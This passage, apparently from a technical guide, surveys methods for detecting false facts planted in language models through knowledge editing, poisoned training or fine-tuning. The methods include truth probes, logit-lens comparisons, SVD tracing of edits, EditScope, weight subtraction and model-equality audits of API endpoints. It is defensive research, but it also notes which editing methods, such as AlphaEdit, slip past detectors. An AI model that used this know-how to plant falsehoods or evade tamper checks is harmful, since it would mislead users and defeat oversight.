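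Part of that result may be unrelated to the false facts, because the questions in the comparison group had no text before them. A few worked examples in a prompt can make a model more confident in its next word even if the examples are true. A fairer comparison would put a true passage of the same length before the other questions. The same study found that GPT-J's original answer was still among the ten most probable after the false passage in more than 60% of cases. A checker who can see those ten answers should therefore read them as well as feeding the probabilities to a classifier.

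Some commercial services return enough information for this. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Grok for the top eight, while Claude returned none. Providers can change these limits at any time.

### Identifying the type of edit

Li and colleagues wanted a detector to tell users whether an edit was harmful. They edited GPT2-XL and three newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B) with 1,157 items of five types: misinformation, bias, offensive replies, harmful advice and ordinary factual updates. They added 275 unedited items on similar subjects, so each classifier had six possible labels. Some classifiers used the last layer's hidden state, and others used the text of the question and answer, with or without the answer's token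 probabilities.

The classifiers chose among six labels. Their average F1 across 92 experiments was 0.745, and even the best one mislabelled 13.82% of items. Much of the evidence suggests that they had learned to recognise topics rather than traces of editing, which makes these scores less encouraging than they would otherwise be.

A classifier that saw only the text of the question and answer scored 0.771 on Llama 3.1 after one kind of edit, compared with 0.861 for the best classifier that also used probabilities. On Qwen2.5, the text-only classifier beat both classifiers that used probabilities. It can do well without detecting an edit because the questions themselves differ. For example, a question about which office Cadwalader Evans held is easy to distinguish from one about how to punish noisy neighbours, whether or not anyone has edited the model.

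The editing method UnKE failed on GPT2-XL. The model gave the intended new answer to 1.4% of questions both before and after editing, yet a classifier using its hidden states still scored 0.809. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits also leave traces. That is possible, but hidden states also reflect the topic of a question, and the classifier may have relied on that instead.

The classifiers did worst at separating edited items from untouched ones on the same subjects, where topic can't help. Adding the full sequence of token probabilities reduced the average number of edited items labelled as untouched from 33.6 to 12.7 per test. It also raised the number of untouched items labelled as edited from 23.6 to 30.6 out of about 83, a false-alarm rate of roughly 37%. Error rates were also high when Li and colleagues ran the classifiers on unedited models.

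The labels are also a problem for anyone looking for a false capital or drug dose. Many of the "misinformation" items were opinions, such as that cheating on taxes is fine because the government steals from people. The factual updates, which were the easiest category for the classifiers to recognise, were about named people and things. A planted falsehood about Australia's capital would look much more like a factual update than like this dataset's misinformation, so a detector of this kind might label it harmless.

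### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and records the hidden state h of its last token at a chosen layer. The probe then computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts both until P(true) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The vector w points in the direction along which the hidden states of true and false statements differ. To test a suspect claim, the checker runs it through the model and applies the same formula to the resulting hidden state.

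A probe can pick up any difference between the true and false statements it is trained on, even one unrelated to truth. Each hidden state of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a probe could almost certainly separate 200 training statements perfectly even if someone had labelled them true and false at random. A high score on the training statements therefore doesn't show that the probe detects truth, and the probe has to work on statements about other subjects before anyone uses it.

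Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probes on 200 statements built from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each statement contained a short description, for example of a Colombian airline, followed by two categories, such as "company" and "plant", and then one of the two as the answer. The airline statement was true if the answer was "company". The probes used activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers confirmed that the probes also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

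The researchers then applied the probes to two-choice questions about the false facts they had planted, such as whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law. They ran each question once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted a planted fact as accepted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

By this strict measure, the probes classified most of the facts planted with synthetic documents as true, except for blatant falsehoods. The training also made the probes classify the real facts as false. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't serve as a fact-checker, because it indicates whether the model represents a claim the way it represents true ones, and successful poisoning changes that representation.

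The probes also accepted many facts that appeared only in the system prompt. Models tend to abandon such facts when challenged, so a reading of "true" can be temporary. Slocum and colleagues added a warning about false training, which they had also used to challenge the model, and acceptance fell more for facts from the prompt than for facts from documents. A checker can run the probe with and without such a warning to see how firmly a claim is established in the model.

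The format of the statements matters too. When the researchers applied the same probes to ordinary chat replies instead of two-choice questions, the probes often misclassified statements even in the original model. A checker should first run the probe on well-known facts in the format the test will use.

### Training a probe to find planted facts

Slocum and colleagues also tried a much harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They trained a probe specifically to distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements, rather than checking whether a general probe classifies the falsehoods as true.

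They used synthetic documents to plant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. Then they trained a probe on true and false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. They included the planted true facts to stop the probe from simply labelling everything learned from synthetic documents as false.

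| Class of false fact planted with documents | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Mostly classified as true | Missed all of them |
| Recent events that the training data covers | Mostly classified as true | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical errors | Mostly classified as true | Identified them as false |
| Blatant errors | Classified as true less often | Identified them as false |

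The adversarial probe works best on blatant falsehoods, which a person can spot without it. The falsehoods it misses are all plausible events.

These results also come from unusually good conditions. The researchers knew which facts they had planted and had planted them all in the same way, so the probe could learn from 19 other falsehoods of the same kind. A checker who has only a suspect model would have to plant true and false facts in a copy of it, train a probe on those, and hope that the attacker's documents left similar traces. Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on facts planted with one person's documents can find facts planted with someone else's.

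### Distinguishable does not mean disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that a model represents a planted fact as false, even while asserting it, just because a probe can separate that fact from true ones. Their results give several reasons for caution.

Leaving the planted true facts out of the probe's training helped it detect more of the false recent events, but it still missed all the events after the model's training data ended. The extra detections must have come from some mark that synthetic documents leave on any fact, true or false, since that is the only new clue the probe could use.

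Including true facts doesn't remove every such clue. To find out what the adversarial probe responded to, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They examined the 20 features that most closely matched the probe's direction. Some concerned falsehood, including one active for false geography, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Another was active for impossible scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. Others were active for text about what is normal, cautious or conventional, and these pushed the probe towards "true".

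The researchers suspect that these last features reflect how often their documents called the planted facts surprising. If so, the probe partly separates surprising claims from unsurprising ones. A model can represent a claim as surprising and still use it. The adversarial probe identified many subtle technical falsehoods, and document-trained models defended facts of the same class in debate and applied them in practical tasks. The comparison is loose, because the debates involved a larger model with one planted fact at a time, but it is evidence against the idea that a model rejects every fact a probe can separate.

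The probe's failure on false claims about events after the training data ended doesn't prove that the documents made the model deeply believe these claims, because the model had never learned what really happened. One such claim was that the December 2024 uprising against Bashar al-Assad failed. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which little changed, were often more plausible than the truth. The model leaned towards many of them before it was trained on the documents. A linear probe can also detect only differences along a single direction, so a more complex classifier might succeed where it fails.

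This matters less if the checker only wants to find tampering, because any reliable trace is useful for that, including one left by the style of the training documents. The practical tasks and challenges from the questioning stage are better than a probe for predicting whether the model will act on a falsehood.

### Following a falsehood through the layers

A checker who knows both the true answer and the suspected false one can compare them inside the model without training a probe. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) did this in *Layer of Truth* while continuing to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The training text covered 52 well-known facts in many styles and wordings, and a chosen share of the passages gave a plausible wrong answer, such as calling the tiger the fastest animal.

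Their main tool was the logit lens. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state at every earlier layer. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the score of the false answer's first token from the score of the true answer's first token. A positive difference means that the true answer scores higher at that layer.

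| Share of passages with the false answer | False replies, all model sizes | Average score difference in the last layers, 3-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% | about −7.3 |

At 50%, the model's last layer already favoured the false answers on average, although at most a third of replies gave them. Like the margin in a direct probe, the scores can reveal damage that doesn't show in the replies. Individual facts also tended to flip suddenly between consecutive saved versions of the model, after long periods with little change, so a developer who tracks important facts during an update should measure them often.

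Churina and colleagues also suggest that a poisoned model still retrieves the right answer early on but fails to carry it through to the output. In the poisoned 3-billion-weight model, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" until about layer 28 of 36, and then scored far lower. With at least half the passages poisoned, the right answer's average lead over the false one, across all 52 facts, also turned sharply negative only in the late layers. If poisoning generally worked this way, a checker could look for answers that are right in the early layers and wrong in the late ones.

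The averages give only weak support for this. In the middle layers, the average difference was close to zero and varied widely between facts, so most models showed no clear preference for either answer there. With 10% poisoning, the preference for the true answer was also strongest in the late layers. The logit lens may be unable to read either answer until the model is close to producing it. The path through the layers also varied a great deal. For example, when the model learned to call a zebra an okapi, the false answer scored higher than the true one as early as layer 9.

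The researchers also replaced a single hidden state in the poisoned model with the matching one from a clean version. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in late layers. But a clean hidden state inserted near the end passes through few poisoned layers before it reaches the output, so late replacements should work best almost regardless of where the model stores the falsehood. The test also requires a clean version of the model, and anyone who has one can compare the two models directly.

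The training was far from a realistic attack, since the text consisted entirely of passages about the 52 facts. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply at every level of poisoning, but much less after similar training on true passages. Late in training, models that had to explain a false answer often repeated the same phrase over and over. A real attacker would want to avoid such obvious damage, and Churina and colleagues' results don't show whether a less noticeable attack would leave the same pattern across the layers.

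A score difference also measures the model's preference after one prompt, and that preference may not hold with other prompts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) criticises tests that compare the probabilities of two answers for this reason, and proposes putting the old and new answers in the same prompt so that the model has to choose between them. A checker can do this by asking "Is Australia's capital Canberra or Sydney?" in both orders, then repeating the question with a short passage supporting each city. If the model scores Sydney higher after the original prompt but Canberra higher whenever both names appear, the planted answer probably depends on the wording, and the checker should try more prompts before deciding how widely it appears.

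## Looking for edits in the weights, without a list of suspect facts

Questioning a model and reading its activations both require a suspect fact. Someone who has the model's weights can search them for edits without one. A large model may hold 100 million facts, but Llama 3 8B has only 32 matrices of the kind that ROME edits, one per layer, so a checker can examine them all.

In their study of tracing edits, Youssef and colleagues tested how much a checker can learn about an edit from the weights. They assumed that the checker has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix, and knows no part of the edited fact. Most of their experiments used ROME to edit one CounterFact fact at a time in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B.

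### Rows that move in the same direction

Youssef and colleagues write the edited matrix with one row for each number in its input, so GPT2-XL's has 6,400 rows of 1,600 numbers. The layer multiplies each row by the matching input number and adds up the results. In this layout, a ROME edit adds a multiple of the same vector u to every row:

wᵢ' = wᵢ + vᵢu

Here u and v are the two vectors from the ROME formula. If most of the vᵢ have the same sign, most rows move in the same direction and become more alike.

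To measure this, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs of rows. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. GPT2-XL's matrix has about 20 million pairs of rows, but there is a shortcut. If s is the sum of all n rows after scaling each to length 1, then

average similarity = (|s|² − n) / (n² − n)

In GPT2-XL, editing raised the average from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the relation, or about 60 to 200 times as high. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.00019 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The rows still pointed in almost unrelated directions, but the edited matrices were easy to distinguish from the unedited matrices of every layer. In these two models, a checker can therefore look for the edited layer by calculating one number per layer and finding the outlier.

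The method fails on Llama 3. In the GPT models, the edit moves more than 80% of the rows in the same direction. With an 80/20 split, 68% of row pairs move in the same direction and 32% in opposite directions, so the average similarity between rows rises. In Llama 3, the split is about 50/50, so the increases and decreases in similarity cancel out.

### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition avoids this problem, because it detects rows that lie along the same line whichever way they point. It splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, or components:

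M = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + σ₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

The vectors a₁, a₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of b₁, b₂, …. Every row of a component is a multiple of the same vector b. The singular value σ is the component's size, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest.

Suppose someone adds a rank-one update to a very small matrix:

```
original       update        edited
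1  0  0        2  2  0       3  2  0
0  1  0    +   2  2  0   =   2  3  0
0  0  2        0  0  0       0  0  2
```

The edited matrix has three components, with singular values 5, 2 and 1:

```
3  2  0       2.5  2.5  0       0  0  0        0.5  -0.5  0
2  3  0   =   2.5  2.5  0   +   0  0  0   +   -0.5   0.5  0
0  0  2       0    0    0       0  0  2        0     0    0
```

The nonzero rows of the largest component point in exactly the same direction as those of the update. So someone with only the edited matrix could recover the update's direction, but not its exact size, because the component has 2.5 where the update has 2.

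Removing the k largest components leaves a bottom-rank approximation. With k = 1, the remaining matrix has rows (0.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 2). This removes the update along with part of the original matrix.

The edit is not always the largest component. If the original matrix had 10 in the corner instead of 2, the singular values would be 10, 5 and 1. The largest component would then come from the original matrix, and the edit would be second.

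### Why the mark is fainter in some models

Youssef and colleagues compared the direction of each ROME update with the components of the edited matrix, for edits from ten relations. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 means the component's rows lie along the same line as the update's.

| Component | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
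| Third | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Because the components are at right angles to each other, the squares of an update's similarities to all of them add up to 1. We can therefore estimate each component's share of the update from the reported averages and standard deviations. In GPT2-XL, the largest component accounts for about 97% of the update. In GPT-J, the largest two account for about 89%. In Llama 3, the largest four account for only about 62%, and the largest 15 for about 78%. Qwen2.5 resembles GPT-J, but with lower similarities.

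In Llama 3, then, a checker who looks only at the largest component will usually miss the edit. Most of the edit is still in just 15 of the 4,096 components, but it is mixed with patterns the matrix already had.

Research on LoRA, another kind of low-rank change, helps explain why models differ. LoRA is a popular form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it changes. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how strong such an update must be to create a new direction among a matrix's ten largest components. This threshold depends on the matrix's singular values before the update. The paper's formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of 9,840 tests.

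With the same training recipe, LoRA created new top directions in 91% of the matrices checked in Mistral-7B and in none of those checked in OLMo-2-7B. The two models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. ROME's updates are not LoRA updates, and nobody has shown that the same formula predicts where they appear. Still, Youssef and colleagues' four models are too few to establish a trend, and the newest date from 2024. Before relying on this method, a checker should make some test edits in a clean copy of the model and see where they appear.

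### Telling an edited matrix from an untouched one

Every matrix has a largest component, so finding one doesn't show that the matrix was edited. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) identify new components by comparing each one with all the components of the original matrix, but a checker may not have the original.

Youssef and colleagues propose a test that needs only the suspect matrix and some unrelated text. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had the model continue each one by five tokens. They repeated this after removing the largest component, then the largest two, and so on up to 15. For each passage, they counted how many different continuations the 16 versions produced.

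GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. This is probably because an edit makes the largest components unusually influential, so removing them changes the output even on unrelated text.

These averages show a difference, but not how often the test would flag an untouched matrix. The researchers also compared each edited matrix with its own original. A checker without the original would have to compare layers with one another, and some layers may naturally be more sensitive than others. Harmless fine-tuning might also raise the count. Running the test on several clean models from the same family would show how much the count normally varies.

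### EditScope: reading out the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope to recover the content of an edit once the edited matrix has been found. It trains part of a model to generate the planted answer from that matrix.

1. Use ROME to make many separate edits in a clean copy of the base model. Save each edited matrix with its planted answer.
2. Add five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and give them random starting vectors. These tokens have no meaning, and they form the whole prompt every time. They stand in for the question, which the checker doesn't know.
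3. Put one edited matrix into the model in place of the original, and run the five tokens through it.
4. Adjust the weights of one layer to make the planted answer more probable, by reducing −log P(planted answer). If the edited matrix is in that layer, leave the matrix itself unchanged.
5. Repeat with the other matrices until accuracy on a separate set of edits stops improving.
6. Put the suspect matrix into the trained model and read the output.

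The prompt never changes, so only the matrix gives a clue to the right answer. The researchers trained on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested on 300 new edits from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations absent from training. The table shows how often EditScope produced the planted answer, averaged over five runs. r-ROME is an improved version of ROME.

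| Accuracy (%) | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

Llama 3's 96.5% is striking, given how little of the edit is in its largest component. The researchers think EditScope works because ROME makes the planted answer far too probable, which also makes edits detectable from the output probabilities. Accuracy was highest when they trained the edited layer or an earlier one, and it fell as they trained later layers. This makes sense if the trained layer learns to give the edited matrix an input that triggers the edit, since a later layer can't change that input.

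The results on unseen relations may somewhat overstate how well EditScope generalizes. CounterFact has several relations whose answers are cities, such as place of birth, place of death and location of headquarters, so an unseen relation can still have familiar answers. EditScope also did slightly worse on a second dataset, built from the Yago knowledge base, where answers tend to be longer.

ROME takes four seconds per edit on GPT-J, so making 700 training edits would take less than an hour. But whoever makes them needs a clean copy of the base model, and someone who has that can often subtract its weights from the suspect model's instead. EditScope would be more useful if one organisation trained it for a popular model and shared it with people who have no trusted original. It might also help with models that have had legitimate fine-tuning, which makes subtraction harder to interpret,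 but the study didn't test that.

EditScope also requires the checker to know where and how the attacker made the edit. In each experiment, the training and test edits used the same method in the same layer. A checker who doesn't know the layer would have to train a version for each layer. EditScope is trained only on edited matrices, so it gives an answer even when there is no edit, and the checker has to confirm that answer in another way.

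### From the answer to the whole fact

If EditScope outputs "Sydney", the edit could concern Australia's capital, a singer's birthplace or a company's headquarters. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to identify the relation. They compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the matrices differ most. They trained a logistic regression on 50 edits per relation and tested it on 50 others.

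| Number of possible relations | Guessing (%) | GPT2-XL (%) | GPT-J (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

The relations in the Yago dataset were easier to tell apart. With 15 relations, accuracy in Llama 3 was 74.3% for Yago and 44.1% for CounterFact, so the result depends heavily on which relations are on the list.

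If errors in the answer and the relation are independent, someone checking Llama 3 would get both right for about 26% of edits when there are 30 possible relations, and for about 76% when there are five. Neither tool identifies the subject. But once the checker has "Sydney" and "capital", asking the model for the capital of every country takes about 200 questions. If the relation is place of birth, there are too many people to ask about, so the checker has to choose likely targets.

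The edited subject is much easier to find with the original weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the difference between the edited and original matrices to pick the edited subjects from a list of candidates. They found over 99% of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### Other editing methods and larger numbers of edits

MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each change five or six matrices, so Youssef and colleagues trained the layer just before the first edited one. Each figure in this table is an average of three runs.

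| Method and model | Seen relations (%) | Unseen relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

EditScope's most serious weakness is its failure on AlphaEdit, because AlphaEdit is public and an attacker can defeat EditScope just by using it. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that ordinary facts hardly use, and the researchers believe this stops the planted answer from becoming so dominant.

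The researchers tested tracing only on models with a single edit. For models with many edits, they tested only whether removing the largest components restores the original answers. At best, it did so in 47% to 81% of cases across the settings below. The number of components they had to remove roughly indicates how widely the edits had spread. The last column shows results for 1,000 edits made in ten successive batches of 100. Dashes mark combinations with no result.

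| Method and model | Components in each matrix | Removed, one edit | Removed, 1,000 edits at once | Removed, ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 1,600 | – | – | 750 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 4,096 | – | 105 | 125 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 54 | 490 | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 33 | 1,065 | 565 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1,600 | 475 | 550 | 465 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 2,162 | 1,065 | 1,165 |

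These numbers are imprecise because the success rate often stays nearly level over a wide range of components removed. For single MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5, it stayed between 44% and 55% when removing anywhere from 8 to 60 components. But the contrast with MEND, where removing one component worked best, is too large to be an accident. A single AlphaEdit edit is spread over hundreds of components, and 1,000 MEMIT edits can be too, so a checker won't find one component that stands for one false fact.

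Several edits in the same matrix can still be separable. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits per model and found that different edits mostly depend on different entries within the largest components. Their method needs the subject and relation of each edit, so it can't discover unknown ones. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that many different ROME and MEMIT edits rely on a shared subset of weights, which a future detector might use.

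### Facts planted by training

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, leaves no comparable mark. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the changes spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions per matrix. The strongest new direction typically had 0.5% of the strength needed to reach the top components in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. Their training data didn't contain planted falsehoods, but there is no reason to expect a false fact to make the changes more concentrated. A search for unusual components will therefore probably miss a fact planted this way, and is even less likely to find one planted through poisoned pretraining data.

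LoRA fine-tuning often leaves new top components, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found in Llama 2 models trained on mathematics and code. Those models were harmless, so new top components show only that someone has fine-tuned the model. Publishers sometimes distribute a LoRA update as a separate file, called an adapter, so a checker can examine the change on its own. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's components and trained a classifier on them. It separated adapters with hidden triggers from harmless ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. The classifier must be trained on examples of poisoned adapters, and a single false fact without a trigger may not produce the same statistics.

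Other researchers have trained models to describe a weight change in words, much as EditScope outputs an answer. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,660 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a hidden favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They trained an adapter that makes such a model name its topic. On new models, its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 in one test, while ordinary questioning scored less than 1.4. The adapter also worked to some extent on fully fine-tuned models, so diffuse changes can sometimes be read. A second adapter, trained on 8,760 models that had each learned about one news event, could summarise the event. But an adapter trained for one of these tasks was essentially useless for the other, which is a problem because a checker rarely knows in advance what kind of change to expect.

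Specific facts have proved much harder to read. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-14B on LoRA updates for 8,592 facts. They kept only facts that the original model answered incorrectly before the update and correctly after it. They also included empty and random updates to teach the model to report when there was nothing to find. When they added an update for a new fact and asked what had changed, the model stated the fact correctly at least once in 100 tries for only 2% of facts. For changes in behaviour, such as a habit of answering in a certain way, the figure was 16%.

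The task is harder than EditScope's because the model has to state the whole fact instead of just the answer. The updates contain some readable information, since the model gave each token of the correct description a probability about 13% higher with the right update than with one for a different fact. That difference is far too small for a checker to work out what someone has taught the model.

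## Comparing the model with a trusted original, and using automated auditors

A checker who has a trusted original can compare the suspect model with it directly, instead of guessing what the original looked like. The first check takes minutes and can prove that a downloaded copy is unaltered. More demanding comparisons can show what changed, or test a model that runs on someone else's servers.

### File hashes and signatures

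A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, gives a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If a downloaded model's hash matches the original's, the two files are identical.

The original model's hash has to come from a source the uploader doesn't control, because anyone who uploads an edited model can publish a matching hash next to it. For example, Mithril Security could have posted a hash on its lookalike EleuterAI page that matched its edited GPT-J.

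A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the developer's public key. A signed provenance record can also list the base model, training data and code used. The signature proves who vouched for the record, but not that the record is complete or that the training data was clean. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would still sign the model.

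A mismatch proves only that the files differ. People often change a model file for innocent reasons, such as storing the weights at lower precision, converting them to another format or splitting them into smaller files. The checker should therefore load both models in the same format and compare each array of weights separately. If 290 of Llama 3 8B's 291 arrays match and the one that differs is a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, an edit is the obvious explanation.

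The small text files that come with the weights need checking too. They usually include a template for formatting conversations, which can contain a default system prompt. A false statement in that prompt could change the model's answers even if every weight matches the original.

### Subtracting the weights

For each matrix that differs, the checker can calculate the change itself:

D = W(suspect) − W(original)

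Subtracting the trusted original's matrix from the edited one recovers the update's exact size as well as its direction, even in models such as Llama 3, because the patterns already in the matrix cancel out.

Splitting D into components then shows how many independent directions the change has, which is a clue to how someone made it.

| Where the weights differ | Sizeable components in each difference | Likely cause |
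|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward matrix in a middle layer | One | A single ROME edit |
| About five feed-forward matrices in neighbouring layers | At most one per edited fact | MEMIT or AlphaEdit |
| A few matrices, mostly in the last layers | A small number | MEND |
| Many matrices | The same small limit in each, such as 16 or 64 | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Nearly all matrices | Hundreds | Full fine-tuning |
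| All matrices, by no more than rounding would cause | None stands out | Conversion to lower precision |

Subtracting the original's weights helps most with AlphaEdit, whose edits are very hard to find without the original. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both calculate a change as the product of two thin matrices with one column for each edited fact, so the difference produced by a batch of n edits has rank at most n. With the original, a checker can spot a single AlphaEdit edit about as easily as a ROME edit.

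The remaining components won't be exactly zero in practice. Models usually store weights in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant digits, so rounding adds a small error to each changed number. A single edit should appear as one large singular value followed by many tiny ones.

The difference D between the two matrices can also help identify the edited subject. A ROME edit changes the layer's output for an input x by Dx, which is large mainly for the edited subject. The checker can run a long list of names through the model, record the input x to the changed matrix for each name, and rank the names by the size of Dx. If someone has edited the model's stored fact about Australia's capital, "Australia" should rank near the top. Sun, Luo and colleagues show that weight differences contain enough information for this. To confirm the result, the checker can restore the original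 matrix and ask for the capital again.

Legitimate fine-tuning makes this comparison harder because it changes the weights almost everywhere. A later edit may still stand out if the top component of one layer's weight difference is much larger than those of neighbouring layers. A falsehood in the fine-tuning data probably won't stand out.

Using the wrong original can also introduce differences unrelated to any edit. For example, subtracting a base model's weights from a chat model's reveals the changes from instruction tuning along with any edit. If the suspect model is available only in quantized form, with its weights rounded to a few bits each, the checker should quantize the original with the same software before comparing them.

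### Testing a model on someone else's servers

Many people use open models through an API, an interface that sends prompts to a provider's servers and returns the replies. They can't see the provider's copy of the weights, so they can't hash it or subtract the published weights from it. But they can download the published weights, run them elsewhere, and test whether the provider's replies come from the same distribution as the published model's.

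Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It works as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect about ten replies to each from both the provider and the reference model, with the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets: average match within the reference replies + average match within the provider's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets.
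4. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, flag the provider.

Suppose the reference always replies "It is Canberra", the provider always replies "It is Sydney", and each word is one token. Replies within each set match in three positions, and replies from different sets match in two, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. If the two models gave the same replies, the distance would be 3 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 0.

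In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried to detect quantization and watermarking (a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). They used 25 prompts, each with a short Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. With ten replies per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

They then applied the test to 31 endpoints (hosted copies of Meta's Llama models) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because differences in numerical precision are common and harmless, they flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. They flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

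Nothing suggests that any of the 11 contained a planted fact. Providers quantize models to save money and sometimes get the settings wrong. A flag therefore means the hosted model isn't behaving like the reference, and the checker still has to find out why.

A precise edit could also pass this test easily. The overall distance is an average over prompts, so if one of 25 prompts concerned the edited fact, its contribution would be divided by 25. If the prompts were taken at random from Wikipedia, most likely none would concern that fact. Falsehoods planted by fine-tuning are easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples. After only 42 training steps, they could detect the change more than half the time from continuations of Wikipedia passages unrelated to code.

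A checker can look for edits by comparing the two models' answers to a list of important facts, one fact at a time. Suppose each model is asked for Australia's capital ten times, and the reference model always answers "Canberra" while the provider's model always answers "Sydney". Shuffling those 20 answers at random would separate them this cleanly about once in 92,000 tries. Even in a test of 5,000 facts, the chance of seeing at least one such split by luck would be only about 5%.

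### Honest settings and dishonest providers

Providers choose settings that affect replies without changing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several that they usually don't document, including default system prompts, penalties for repetition, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. If a test compares the provider with a single reference setup, these settings can make the same model look like a different one.

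*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit designed to detect swapped models raised an alarm after various changes.

| What changed | Audits that raised an alarm (%) |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8 |
| Much higher temperature | 30 |
| Temperature of zero | 60 |
| Amount of reasoning before the answer | 61 |
| A different base model | 78 |

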